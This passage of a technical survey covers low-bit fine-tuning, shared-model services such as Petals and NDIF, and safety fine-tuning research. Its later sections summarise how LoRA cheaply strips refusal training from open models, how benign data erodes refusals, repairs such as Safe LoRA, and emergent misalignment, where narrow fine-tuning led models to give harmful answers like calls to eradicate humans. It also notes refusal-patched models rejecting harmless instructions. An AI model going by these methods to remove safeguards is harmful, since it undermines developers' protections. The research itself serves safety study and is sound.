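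Islam's own method tries to recover some of the lost speed by keeping a fifth of the layers at 16 bits, so they need no conversion. This made training 4.8% faster with no loss of accuracy. The method selects the layers that rounding damages most, but in control experiments a random selection worked just as well.

Researchers still use the original QLoRA recipe. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko, 2026) used NF4, double quantization and a paged optimizer to train a 3B model to describe proteins. The frozen weights took 2.6 GB, and training on about 70,000 proteins took 7.2 hours on one A100.

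#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write many answers before each update, and NF4 makes this slow because the GPU must look up every weight in a table before using it. *QeRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, MIT and two universities in China, replaces NF4 with NVFP4 and a faster conversion program. For a 7B model, this shrinks the weights from 15.2 GB to 5.9 GB, and training runs at 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 times for QLoRA with NF4. QeRL can also train a 32B model on one 80 GB H100, although the scores in the paper come from models trained on eight.

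*QeRL* also argues that rounding noise improves reinforcement learning by making the model try more varied answers. The results support this only in part. On grade-school mathematics, a 3B model scored 83.3% with NVFP4 and 76.1% with 16-bit LoRA, but it also scored 76.1% with NF4 and only 73.4% with MXFP4. If noise alone helped, those two formats should have beaten 16-bit LoRA too. *QeRL* then adds extra random noise that fades during training. Averaged over four harder tests, this raised the 32B model's score from 41.4% to 45.6%, close to the 46.2% of full fine-tuning, but lowered the 7B model's from 37.0% to 36.4%. Three of the four tests have only 30 or 40 problems each, so differences of this size are uncertain, and the evidence for the memory savings is much stronger.

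Reinforcement learning often keeps a second copy of the model on the GPU to generate answers, and this copy is idle while the adapter trains. *What Broke & Why* describes a setting in the training library Unsloth that frees memory by removing the idle copy during each update. In a LoRA run on a 32B model, this raised the maximum text length from 3,600 to 6,100 tokens. The same source reports that the 4-bit weights of a 30B mixture-of-experts model take up about 18 GB, but that loading the model requires about 80 GB of disk space and main memory because the software starts from the 16-bit version.

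#### Offloading the experts

For the largest mixture-of-experts models, even 4-bit weights need many GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 346 GB in QLoRA's format. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes a different way to train such a model with LoRA. The attention layers stay on the GPUs, while the experts stay in main memory at 16 bits and run on the computer's processor. This is practical because each token uses only 8 experts per layer, so the processor does only a small part of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need.

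Training DeepSeek-V3 this way took 1.2 to 1.3 TB of main memory and about 70 GB of GPU memory, which two 48 GB cards can provide. It ran at 40 tokens per second, so a million tokens would take about seven hours. On a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 58% to 79%. KVCache-AI presents this only as a demonstration that the system works, because most of its tests used a single dataset of at most 20,000 examples.

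## Sharing one large model over a network: Petals and NDIF

BLOOM takes up about 88 GB even with 4-bit weights, more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. Researchers without enough hardware can use a model that runs on other people's GPUs. Petals, released in 2022, splits a model among volunteers' computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which began in 2024, keeps whole models on a publicly funded cluster. Unlike commercial chatbot services, both let researchers read and change a model's activations.

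### How Petals runs a model

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals as part of BigScience, the collaboration that made BLOOM. The model consists of 70 blocks, each with an attention step and a feedforward layer. A block takes in a hidden state, a list of 14,336 numbers for every token, and passes an updated one to the next block. Nothing else has to move between blocks, so different computers can run them. In Petals, a server is a volunteer's computer that holds some of the blocks on its GPU, and the client is the program on the user's own computer. Generating text works as follows:

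1. Each server loads as many consecutive blocks as its GPU can hold. It lists these blocks and its speed in a directory that the participating computers maintain together.
2. The client measures the network delay to the servers and searches for the fastest chain that covers every block.
3. The client converts the text into vectors with the model's embedding layer, which it stores itself. For BLOOM, this requires 12 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU.
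4. The first server runs its blocks on these vectors and sends the resulting hidden states to the next server, with a copy to the client. The other servers do the same in turn.
5. The client uses the final hidden state to choose the next token, then sends that token through the chain. Each server has kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens, so only the new token's hidden state has to travel.

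When a server drops out, its keys and values are lost. The client has stored all of that server's inputs, so it finds another server with the same blocks and sends them together. The replacement recomputes the missing keys and values, while the other servers continue using theirs.

In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) compared this method with two simpler ones. They ran a 7.1B version of BLOOM on four GPUs and made a fixed share of the transfers between them fail. The table gives the speed in tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens.

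| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 transfers fails | 1 in 1,000 fails | 1 in 100 fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start again after a failure | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | Not finished in an hour |
| Store nothing and recompute the whole text for each token | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Petals | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

Sending 1,024 tokens through four servers takes about 4,096 transfers. If one transfer in 1,000 fails, only about 2% of attempts finish without a failure, so restarting from the beginning after each failure is impractical for long texts. The team attributed Petals' lower speed in runs without failures to its less mature code.

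Volunteers also come and go, which can leave some blocks with too few servers. The block with the least combined server speed limits the whole system, so a new server loads the slowest blocks. Existing servers regularly check whether to switch blocks, but switch only if the total speed would rise by at least 20%, because switching erases the stored keys and values. In a simulation of 206 servers that went online and offline in a daily cycle, this procedure mostly kept the total speed within 10% to 15% of the best possible. When servers chose their blocks at random, they usually failed to cover the whole model, which made it unusable.

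### Why 8-bit weights matter more over a network

Borzunov and colleagues designed Petals for servers with as little as 8 GB of GPU memory. At 16 bits, BLOOM takes up 352 GB and would fill 44 such servers. Petals uses LLM.int8() to reduce this to 176 GB, which fills 22. Halving the number of servers also roughly halves the network delay for each token and makes a server failure in the chain less likely.

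Those counts are based on filling every card completely with weights, but servers hold whole blocks. A BLOOM block has about 2.5 billion parameters, so an 8 GB card can hold one block at 16 bits and at most three at 8 bits. By this count, 8-bit weights cut the number of servers from 70 to 24, a larger reduction than in the paper's estimate.

Petals also rounds the hidden states to 8 bits before sending them. This halves the data sent, with no noticeable effect on the generated text.

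### Petals against offloading

The main alternative for a group with one GPU was offloading the weights to ordinary memory. The table combines results for BLOOM from the 2022 and 2023 papers, all with 8-bit weights. The first speed column is for generating one text, and the second is for processing 64 texts of 128 tokens each at once.

| Set-up | Network | Tokens per second, writing one text | Tokens per second, processing 64 texts |
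| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three A100s in one machine | None | 2.46 | 279.5 |
| Petals, three A100 servers | 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Petals, three A100 servers | 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.66 | 182.0 |
| Petals, three A100 servers | 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 1.23 | 112.2 |
| Petals, 12 simulated smaller servers | 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.24 | 66.0 |
| Petals, 12 simulated smaller servers | 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 0.57 | 44.3 |
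| Petals, 14 real servers | Internet | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading to one A100, theoretical limit | None | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading to one A100, measured | None | 0.05 | 152.4 |

The 14 real servers belonged to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America, and most had desktop or workstation cards. Petals generated 0.83 tokens per second, which was 4.6 times the theoretical maximum speed of offloading and about 17 times its measured speed. At these rates, a 200-token answer takes about four minutes with Petals and more than an hour with offloading as measured.

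Network delay slows text generation far more than low bandwidth does. One compressed hidden state is about 14 KB, which a 100 Mbit/s connection transmits in about a millisecond, so reducing the bandwidth tenfold had little effect on generation speed with the three A100 servers. A 100-millisecond delay added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with 12, or 0.07 to 0.08 seconds per server.

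Petals had almost no advantage over offloading when processing many texts at once. Offloading copies each weight to the GPU once for all 64 texts, or 8,192 tokens, whereas Petals has to send the hidden states of all those tokens between servers. One A100 with enough RAM processed 152 tokens per second, nearly as many as the 14 real servers. Many experiments on a model's internals only run a fixed set of texts through it, so offloading was a reasonable choice for them. Petals was much better for conversations and for experiments where the model writes long answers one at a time.

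The 2023 paper also tested whether ten owners of 24 GB RTX 3090s would do better by pooling their cards through Petals or by offloading separately. When all ten generated text at the same time, each got 1.17 tokens per second through Petals on a fast network and 0.34 on a slow network with a long delay, compared with 0.04 from offloading. For batches of 64 texts, pooling reached 131 tokens per second on the fast network, compared with 109 from offloading. Offloading was faster than pooling on the two slower networks, where pooling reached only 17 and 28.

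With 4-bit weights, Llama 2 70B ran on three servers with 16 GB T4 cards at 2.29 tokens per second, or 1.57 with a 100-millisecond network delay. Offloading on the same type of card produced 0.14 tokens per second.

### How many people can train on the same servers

In Petals, the servers store the original weights without changing them, while each client stores and updates the parameters it is training. The simplest case is prompt tuning, which trains artificial tokens placed before the text. The client sends these tokens and a batch of texts through the chain of servers, computes the error from the final hidden states, and sends the error signal back through the servers in reverse order. The servers return the gradient for the artificial tokens, and the client uses it to update them.

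Servers process a user's trained tokens like any other input, so several people can train for different tasks on the same blocks without affecting one another, and none of them needs a separate copy of BLOOM. Borzunov and colleagues note that the interface can also support LoRA. Recovering from failures is easier during training than during text generation because training stores no keys and values between batches, so the client only has to resend the failed batch.

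Training a 176B model this way is possible but slow. With three A100 servers and batches of 32 texts, prompt tuning processed 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass. At those speeds, one pass through a million tokens would take about 4.4 hours. The client doesn't need a GPU to train the model to sort texts into two categories. On a CPU, training it to predict text is 5 to 10 times slower, because the client must compute a score for each of the 250,880 entries in BLOOM's vocabulary.

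### Strangers' computers

The servers that run the first blocks can reconstruct the user's text from the vectors they receive. Petals' documentation therefore recommends a private swarm, a separate network of trusted computers, for sensitive data. This restriction matters for safety research, which often involves harmful requests or unpublished tests. A private swarm is still practical for several labs that know each other, but they have to supply all the GPUs.

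A faulty or malicious server can also return wrong hidden states. This might give a chatbot user a strange answer, but in an experiment on a model's internals it could change the result without anyone noticing. The 2022 paper proposed that servers put up a deposit, which they would lose if someone proved their output wrong. In 2023, the team instead suggested having special computers send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban servers that fail. Both were ideas for future work. A client can already partly protect itself by running the same text through two separate chains and comparing the results, which doubles the computation.

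Volunteers face less risk, because hosting a server doesn't let others run their own code on it. But they have little reason to contribute, since anyone can use the public swarm without providing a GPU. Borzunov and colleagues suggested rewarding volunteers with points they could exchange for faster service.

The public swarm worked at first. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ran BLOOM through it from Google Colab on 2 January 2023, after downloading 8 GB of the model. In 2026, Petals shows little sign of upkeep. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists no active maintainers for it. The last numbered release dates from September 2023 and the last change to the code from September 2024. The chat application's code has not changed since April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The project's website was still online in February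 2026, where Borzunov and colleagues offered models up to Llama 3.1 405B and speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B. Volunteers can keep servers running without new code, but it is unclear whether the swarm still has enough of them to run a whole model, which makes it risky to rely on for a study in late 2026.

Safety results that depended on the public swarm are also hard to find. Later research has mostly studied Petals as a system. Hakim and Hasan (2025), in *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, designed a different way to choose the chain of servers. They reported that the public swarm did not allow modified code, and they lacked the hardware for a private one, so they never tested their method.

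Other projects have taken up the idea. SwarmLLM, a small volunteer network, was running in 2026. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at institutions that already own large clusters. Schedulers on these clusters are built for jobs that start and finish, and often lack the tools to keep a model continuously available.

### NDIF and NNsight

When a researcher using Petals changes a hidden state in the middle of the model, the hidden state has to travel to the researcher's computer and back. NDIF sends the experiment to the model instead. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF, a service that runs these experiments on models it has already loaded. A team at Northeastern University built both. In the same paper, the team surveyed 184 interpretability papers and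 found that most of those published since February 2023 studied small, weak models.

One example in the paper uses Llama-3.1-8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". A few lines of code set three numbers in the model's 17th block to 10 at the last token, which makes the model invert its answer, for example writing "lie" instead of "truth". Adding one setting runs the code on NDIF instead of the researcher's own GPU. A group can therefore develop an experiment on a small model and then run nearly the same code on a much larger one.

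#### The intervention graph

NNsight represents an experiment as an intervention graph. The model itself is already a graph, in which values (V) feed into operations (A), and each operation produces a new value. The experiment adds its own values (V′) and operations (A′), and two kinds of connections link it to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes a value back into the model. In the example, the experiment takes the input to one layer, replaces three numbers and returns the result. The model then continues from there. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't use the output of a later layer to change an earlier one in the same pass.

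NNsight traces the researcher's code and records the operations as a graph without running them. It can check the sizes and types of the data locally, which catches many mistakes before the experiment uses a shared GPU. It then sends the graph to NDIF as text. The server runs the model, carries out the recorded operations at the right points, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. For very large models, NDIF splits each layer among several GPUs. Every GPU receives the whole graph but handles only its own part of the weights.

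This design lets many people share one loaded copy of a model. Each experiment is separate from the model's own graph, so it makes no permanent changes to the model. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar experiments, lets researchers run arbitrary code alongside the model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sharing a model that way is unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

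According to its developer guide, NNsight now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. Since January 2026, NNsight (2026) has sent remote experiments as source code rather than compiled Python, so they work across more software versions. The experiments still run next to the model, which preserves the savings in data transfer. But the safety argument from the 2024 paper does not automatically carry over, because a server that accepts source code has to restrict what the code can do, whereas a graph's format already limits this. Petals avoids the problem by keeping custom code on the user's computer, but it has to send the hidden states over the network.

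#### How NDIF compares with Petals and with local GPUs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed private copies of Petals and NDIF on a machine with one A6000 GPU and connected to it over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast at plain inference. For a fair comparison, the team had both return the final hidden states, although NDIF could have returned just the next token.

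They then compared the two systems on activation patching, a standard method for finding which parts of a model matter for an answer. Researchers save activations from a run on one text, insert them into a run on another, and measure how the answer changes. NDIF was much faster because it did everything on the server and returned only the final measurement, while Petals had to send the hidden states to the client, wait for the change, and receive them back.

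A rough calculation shows why this matters more for large models. For a 70B model with a width of 8,192, the 16-bit hidden states of 32 sentences with 20 tokens each take about 10.5 MB. Sending them both ways at 60 MB per second takes 0.35 seconds. Patching each of the 80 layers in turn would add 28 seconds of transfers per batch, whereas the measurements take only a few kilobytes.

The test used one GPU and one machine for each system, so it left out the delays of a long Petals chain and the wait when many people use NDIF. It is good evidence that moving the experiment saves time, but a poor guide to how long a researcher would wait on either public service.

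On a local GPU, NNsight is about as fast as similar libraries. Activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B took 0.335 seconds with NNsight and 0.332 to 0.352 seconds with three others. Running NNsight remotely on NDIF added a roughly constant delay, whatever the model's size. In the team's tests with OPT models, NDIF was faster than a local H100 machine for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF also saves users the time needed to load the weights, which is longer for larger models.

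### What NDIF hosts and who pays for it

In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which apparently means ready for immediate use. It listed Llama 3.1 405B and the 671B DeepSeek R1 as "warm". NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load other models on request, including checkpoints from different stages of training.

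NDIF has one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The H200s have a total of about 1.1 TB of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 takes about 671 GB at 8 bits, so the H200 machine can't hold both at once. This is probably why neither is always loaded. Either model is still far too large for the four GPUs that a typical academic had in 2024.

Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can install NNsight, and the server software is open source too, so other institutions can run their own service. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a compatible cluster for European researchers. NDIF can't provide access to closed models such as GPT or Claude, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same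 kind of access without releasing their weights.

NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. That is much stronger evidence of use than exists for Petals, although the total doesn't separate experiments on the shared cluster from those that researchers ran with NNsight on their own GPUs.

Most of NDIF's money comes from the US National Science Foundation. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern, and HigherGov, which tracks US government awards, lists a four-year agreement from May 2024 with $6.19 million committed so far. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, supported several members of the team. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* (2025), an official record of US research computers, lists Delta's GPU service as ending on 31 August 2027. Unless someone extends that date,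 NDIF will need other hardware before its grant runs out in 2028.

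## Safety experiments that fine-tune a model

Experiments on NDIF leave a model's weights unchanged, but answering some safety questions requires changing them. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Researchers therefore want to know how much fine-tuning weakens this safety training and how to repair the damage. They also deliberately train flaws into models to learn how such flaws arise and how to detect them. LoRA made these experiments much cheaper, but its results don't always hold for full fine-tuning.

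### Safety training and the release of weights

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported undoing the safety training of a 70B open-weight model with one GPU and less than $200. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A model's refusals are therefore weak evidence that its weights are safe to release. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before release. They thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse, and acknowledged that open weights make some research possible.

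### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also damage safety training by accident. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023. Hsu, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Safe LoRA* (2024), a paper from a Taiwanese university and IBM Research. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, with no harmful examples added. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the average rose from 1.06 before fine-tuning to 2.25 after it.

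The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose much more sharply, from 3% to 87%. This measure exaggerates the damage because it counts every answer that lacks certain set phrases as harmful. If 87% of the answers had been fully harmful, the average rating would have been about 4.5. The result also depends on the model, since the share rose by only about 3 percentage points with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a suitable learning rate.

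Data that looks harmless may contain harmful examples. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), from Edinburgh and EPFL in Switzerland, studied models that developers had fine-tuned to answer questions about images. They ran an automatic classifier over the training data of one such model, LLaVA, and found 247 unsafe examples. They then compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the text model it was built from, using only text questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe questions that each model answered instead of refusing.

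| Model | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, before image training | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 26.5 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 31.0 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning on cleaned data | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA on cleaned data | 21.5 | 10.5 |

Removing the flagged examples restored only part of the lost safety. The classifier probably missed some, but the models had also become more compliant in general. The 7B model answered 74% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo, before full fine-tuning and 91% after. Some of the lost refusals were therefore unnecessary ones.

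LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning on the original data. Zong and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from a small number of examples with LoRA, including the harmful ones. The two methods were about equal on the cleaned data at 7B, but LoRA still did worse on this test at 13B. The test has only 200 unsafe questions, so a gap of four points is eight questions, and the evidence for a general difference is weak.

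To repair the models, the team built a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 questions and answers, including refusals. Mixing this set into the original training data or fine-tuning on it afterwards greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss of usefulness.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

Safe LoRA repairs a finished adapter without any new data or training. It relies on the fact that most developers of open models publish both a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat model, which has also had instruction and safety training. For each weight matrix, Hsu and colleagues compute the difference

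V = W_chat − W_base

and assume that it captures the directions that matter for safety. They then keep only the part of the adapter's update ΔW that lies in those directions:

ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ × ΔW

The method makes this replacement only where the cosine similarity between ΔW′ and ΔW falls below a threshold. A low similarity means that most of the update points away from the changes made by safety training. Elsewhere the adapter is unchanged, so it can keep what it learned.

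The exact formula has a mathematical problem, because it returns ΔW unchanged whenever V is a square matrix of full rank. The version that Hsu and colleagues adopted replaces the projection with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. It takes 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds and worked better in most of their comparisons. C favours the directions that safety training changed most. It isn't a true projection, though. The factors by which it scales the different directions add up to ‖V‖, which is small compared with the thousands of directions in a layer, so C probably shrinks most of the update.

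When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat only on harmful examples and then applied Safe LoRA to every adapted layer, safety and general answer quality both returned almost exactly to their original values, as they would have if the team had deleted the adapter.

A test on summarising conversations is more convincing, because the model had something useful to learn. The original model scored 34% on word overlap with human summaries. After LoRA training on 1,000 conversations mixed with 100 harmful examples, it scored 50.7%, but its harmfulness rating rose to 2.63. Safe LoRA changed about 11% of the adapted layers, which lowered the rating to 1.30 and kept the summary score at 49.8%. On the Alpaca model, it lowered harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09 and raised answer quality from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Answer quality before fine-tuning was 6.31.

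Safe LoRA's advantage over simpler repairs was smaller on Llama-3-8B. It had to change about 35% of the layers, and mixing a few safe examples into the summarisation data worked slightly better, with a harmfulness rating of 1.24 against Safe LoRA's 1.27. Safe LoRA also worked after full fine-tuning of the 7B model, so the repair doesn't depend on fine-tuning with LoRA.

### A safety patch trained only on refusals

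LoRA can also make a model safer. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues at Peking University trained adapters on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals, each paired with a safe answer. They compared this with full fine-tuning on the same data, both alone and mixed with 12,000 general examples. The table shows the percentage of prompts in a different jailbreak set that produced an unsafe answer, along with percentage scores on MMLU and competition mathematics.

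| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, refusals and general data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, refusals only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 29.6 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| | Full, refusals only | 0.1 | 45.2 | 59.4 |
| | Full, refusals and general data | 14.5 | 74.7 | 65.4 |
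| | LoRA, refusals only | 6.1 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone made the models safest but much less useful. The 8B model scored 9.3% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the score. Mou and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often refused harmless instructions. Adding general data prevented most of this but also removed much of the added safety. LoRA removed most unsafe answers and kept the other scores within a few points, without any general data.

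The team also added patches in sequence, as a developer might when new jailbreaks appear. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. On the 8B model, unsafe answers fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, while MMLU dropped by less than a point.

Mou and colleagues explain the result geometrically. They compared the strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weights and found a similarity below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that a safety update can't interfere with the model's other abilities if its directions are at right angles to the original ones. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so a low similarity is weak evidence of a special "safety subspace". The intruder dimensions that cause forgetting also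 differ from the original directions, so this difference alone can't protect a model's abilities.

A simpler explanation is that the LoRA runs changed the models' behaviour less. Full fine-tuning on refusals brought unsafe answers closer to zero than LoRA did in every model, and a shorter full fine-tuning run might have preserved more of the models' other abilities. The benchmarks don't measure how often the patched models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

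Safe LoRA and safety patches help people who want to keep a model safe, but they don't solve the problem that Lermen and colleagues raised, because someone with the weights can leave out the patch or train the model again. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make safety training itself more robust by adding a short final stage that tests the model with randomly disturbed weights.

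### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls to eradicate humans. The team gave the name "emergent misalignment" to harmful behaviour that results from training on narrow, flawed data but extends far beyond the subject of that data.

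*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two control experiments, one where the training answers contained secure code and one where the data presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depends on the apparent purpose of the code as well as on learning to write insecure code.

In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do with great power, and another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned by this measure.

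Betley and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using rank-32 LoRA. The rate was much lower, 4.7%, but outside researchers could examine this model's weights and activations, unlike GPT-4o's. Drake and Eberstadt followed the same recipe and measured 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). With LoRA, the experiment can fit on one 80 GB GPU.

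Turner, Soligo and colleagues made emergent misalignment easier to study in 2025 by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. They produced it in models from 0.5B to 32B parameters, using LoRA for the larger ones and full fine-tuning up to 14B. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. On a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, for example, such an adapter has only 10,240 trained parameters, so researchers have a very small change to analyse.

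Some groups now work with much smaller hardware. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes QLoRA training of four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters on the insecure-code data. The group had to limit texts to 512 tokens for one 2B model because its own machine didn't have enough memory for the 1,024 tokens used with the others.

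### Model size and measurement

Small models are useful for this research only if they show the same effect as large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) on 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure and secure code, using rank-32 LoRA and two random seeds. They had each version complete 240 sentences and counted an effect only if the insecure-code version did significantly worse than the secure-code one.

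Only Qwen3-235B and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200B. For insecure code, the models that fit on a typical university machine may therefore be too small to show the effect reliably.

By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on openly reckless medical advice became misaligned on the same test. This makes advice data more practical for groups with few GPUs. But it provides weaker evidence of generalisation, because some of the test sentences also concern people's safety, so a model may partly be repeating what it learned in training.

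Saved checkpoints showed that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with an effect, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, for example, the model had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. Early stopping didn't work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier in training.

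The largest comparison of datasets found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained 104 LoRA adapters at ETH Zürich, one for each combination of eight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

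Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers showing the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows it. The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.22 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B. Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect. Some of the change in Ministral may be lost ability rather than misalignment, since its scores on ordinary benchmarks also fell by nearly seven points.

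Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.001, possibly because it was trained with LoRA. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. The adapters covered the feedforward parts of all 64 layers but left the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48 unchanged, which Domingues and colleagues suggest limited what the adapters could do. The low score may therefore reflect this way of training the model rather than a general resistance to emergent misalignment.

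A low misalignment rate on the usual eight questions is also poor evidence that fine-tuning left a model's behaviour unchanged. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0% on those questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination.

Small details of the training data can also mislead researchers. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples could correct a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

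### The same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Much of the evidence from open models comes from LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt, at the University of Oxford, tested whether full fine-tuning gives the same result. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the general model rather than the coding one, on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues and on secure answers to the same requests. Each run used the same text format and made one pass through the data. The LoRA runs used rank 32 on all linear layers and fit on a single GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer. Full fine-tuning took eight 80 GB H100s. 32B was the largest size at which the team could practically do both.

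The table shows misaligned answers as a percentage of all answers to the eight questions. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct | After insecure code | 3.41 | 0.34 |
| Instruct | Difference from secure code | 3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | After insecure code | 1.84 | 0.06 |
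| Base | Difference from secure code | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The contrast held across four random seeds. Lower LoRA ranks produced more misalignment: 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one run at each rank. The 7B and 14B versions stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so a research group limited to those sizes would have missed the pattern.

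Full fine-tuning made the models answer many questions in code, which could have hidden misaligned opinions. To check this, the team fully fine-tuned the coding version of the model and asked it to reason before answering. This raised the share of answers in prose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

#### The proposed cause

Earlier research had found a direction in models' activations, often called a misaligned persona, that corresponds to misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt propose that low-rank LoRA strengthens this existing direction because that is an easy way to make insecure code more likely. They suggest that full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn insecure code as a separate skill without strengthening that direction.

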